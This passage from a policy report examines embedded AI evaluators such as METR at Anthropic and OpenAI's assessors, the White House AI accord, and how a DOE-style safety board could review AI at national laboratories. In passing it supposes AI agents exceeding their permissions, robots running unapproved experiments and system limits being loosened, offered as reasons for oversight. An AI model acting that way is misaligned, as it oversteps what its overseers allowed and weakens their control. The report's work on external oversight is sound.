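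Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture is harder to reconcile with independence. The company will pay Accenture directly for the work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes donations and accepts no payment from the companies, although they give it free use of their models.

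OpenAI's program is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names METR and three other research organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, as its assessors. Depending on the assessment, they can see material such as source code, training data and unfinished models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

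Altman had promised "employee-like access". But Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without OpenAI's advance approval. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the program did not meet Altman's pledge.

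OpenAI linked its program to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire or work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and have a board committee oversee all of this, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord is voluntary. It does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

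| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Access | Who sees the results | Does it cover federal laboratories? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Similar to that of the company's risk staff, with exceptions | The public, after narrow redactions | No |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI | Set separately for each assessment | OpenAI and, through published reports, the public | No |
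| White House accord | Each company | Not specified | A committee of the company's board | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | DOE does the testing | Code, training data and weights on request | The developer and Congress | Probably not DOE; perhaps some contractors |

Illinois law requires audits of private AI developers. Two of DOE's science laboratories, Argonne and Fermilab, are in Illinois, but a state law is unlikely to apply to them. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), a case about a DOE uranium plant in Ohio, the Supreme Court explained that under the Constitution a state cannot directly regulate a federally owned facility, even one run by a private contractor, unless Congress clearly allows it. Congress has allowed states to regulate hazardous waste at federal facilities, and it would have to give similar permission before a state could require AI audits there.

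The federal government has also reviewed companies' models itself. In June 2026 it put two Anthropic models under export controls, which effectively took them off the market until the company strengthened their security, according to Fortune (2026). The White House later declined to publish its framework for evaluating models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". If the White House applied the framework to a Genesis model, it would be judging its own program by criteria that outsiders could not check.

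### What outside access has produced so far

In a project that began before the embedded program, METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. In November, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

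METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An outsider would have struggled to reach that conclusion from the public report alone.

But readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the nonprofit found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown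 Calls* (2026). He may be right, but he acknowledged that the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

### The board's features applied to AI

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The safety board is a closer precedent for DOE, but that comparison is this report's own rather than one from the companies, the evaluators or the senators.

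The board's access would be the most useful feature to copy. By law, the board decides what information it needs, while Anthropic and OpenAI decide what their evaluators may see. A reviewer of AI at the laboratories would want incident reports, records of failed tests, logs of what agents did and a record of who loosened a system's limits. Some of this material should exist already. DOE's description of one Genesis challenge, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security*, calls for "end-to-end audit logs".

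DOE may not have the weights or training data of a commercial model it only rents. The right of access would therefore have to extend to suppliers, either in the law or in DOE's contracts. Congress would also have to define the reviewer's jurisdiction by what an AI system does, such as whether it controls hazardous equipment, supports a safety analysis or is about to be released to the public. If DOE decided which systems qualified, it could narrow the reviewer's oversight, as it used hazard categories to narrow the Board's in 2018.

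Resident staff would be harder to place because AI work, unlike a plutonium building, can move between sites. Researchers may train a model at one laboratory, run it on another's computers and use it to direct experiments at a third. It would make more sense to assign a resident to a project than to a site. The 2022 agreement between DOE and the board offers a good standard, since it gives resident inspectors access equivalent to site employees'. On an AI project, such access would include the internal messages and informal conversations that OpenAI's assessors mostly lack.

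The board's public reports on the Savannah River fire and other accidents described events that DOE had barely explained. An outside reviewer of AI work could do the same when an agent exceeds its permissions or a robot runs an unapproved experiment. Like METR, the reviewer should also be allowed to disclose when a company has redacted something and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material. The board gets no such explanation with NNSA's redacted Nevada reports. Apollo negotiated a similar right to explain the limits on its work at OpenAI.

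The Secretary must answer the board's recommendations publicly, whereas McCandlish answered METR voluntarily. A duty to reply would force DOE to explain why it thought a model was safe despite a reviewer's doubts. The board's deadlines, which give DOE months to reply and produce a plan, are too long for this, because DOE might have replaced the model by then. The letters DOE left unanswered in 2026 also show that a deadline is of limited use if nothing happens when DOE misses it.

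The board's lack of power to give orders would matter most for an open-weight release, which nobody can undo, and least for work inside a laboratory, where DOE can change its mind and tighten a robot's limits the next day. Congress could keep the reviewer advisory but forbid DOE to release a model until it had published a reply to the reviewer's findings, even if that reply rejected them.

### Objections

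One objection is that a reviewer would have no agreed standards to apply. OpenAI says there are none for embedded evaluations, and the companies in the accord have only promised to develop some. But the board can work without settled standards, as it did with the lithium-ion batteries in Nevada. A reviewer can also start by holding an organization to its own rules, as METR did with Anthropic's warning threshold. For this to work, DOE would have to publish what result would stop it from using or releasing a model.

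AI systems also change so quickly that a review may be out of date when it appears. METR published its conclusions about Anthropic's July 15 models on November 5, almost four months later. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testers who see only the finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Reviewers stationed permanently at the laboratories would help because they could warn DOE privately while the work was going on, though their public reports would still lag.

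The shortage of experts is harder to answer. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He added that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that evaluators with an employee's access receive as many documents as an employee does. METR is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the board had no dedicated AI staff in September 2025. DOE's laboratories have many suitable people, but they would be reviewing their colleagues or a likely future employer. A new reviewer would have to concentrate on a few dangerous uses and would miss problems elsewhere.

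The need for secrecy is a stronger reason to restrict what a reviewer publishes than to restrict what it sees. The board's engineers have security clearances and read weapons information that they are not allowed to release. An AI reviewer could work under the same rules, but the public would then have to trust the reviewer on the most sensitive questions, as METR's readers now have to trust METR.

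Gil argued against delay in April, saying, "The only thing we don't have a luxury on is time" (Liu, 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). An adviser that cannot stop work should cause little delay, although scientists would have to spend time answering its questions. Requiring a reply before a model's release would delay the release, perhaps by a few weeks, which seems reasonable for a model that DOE can never recall.
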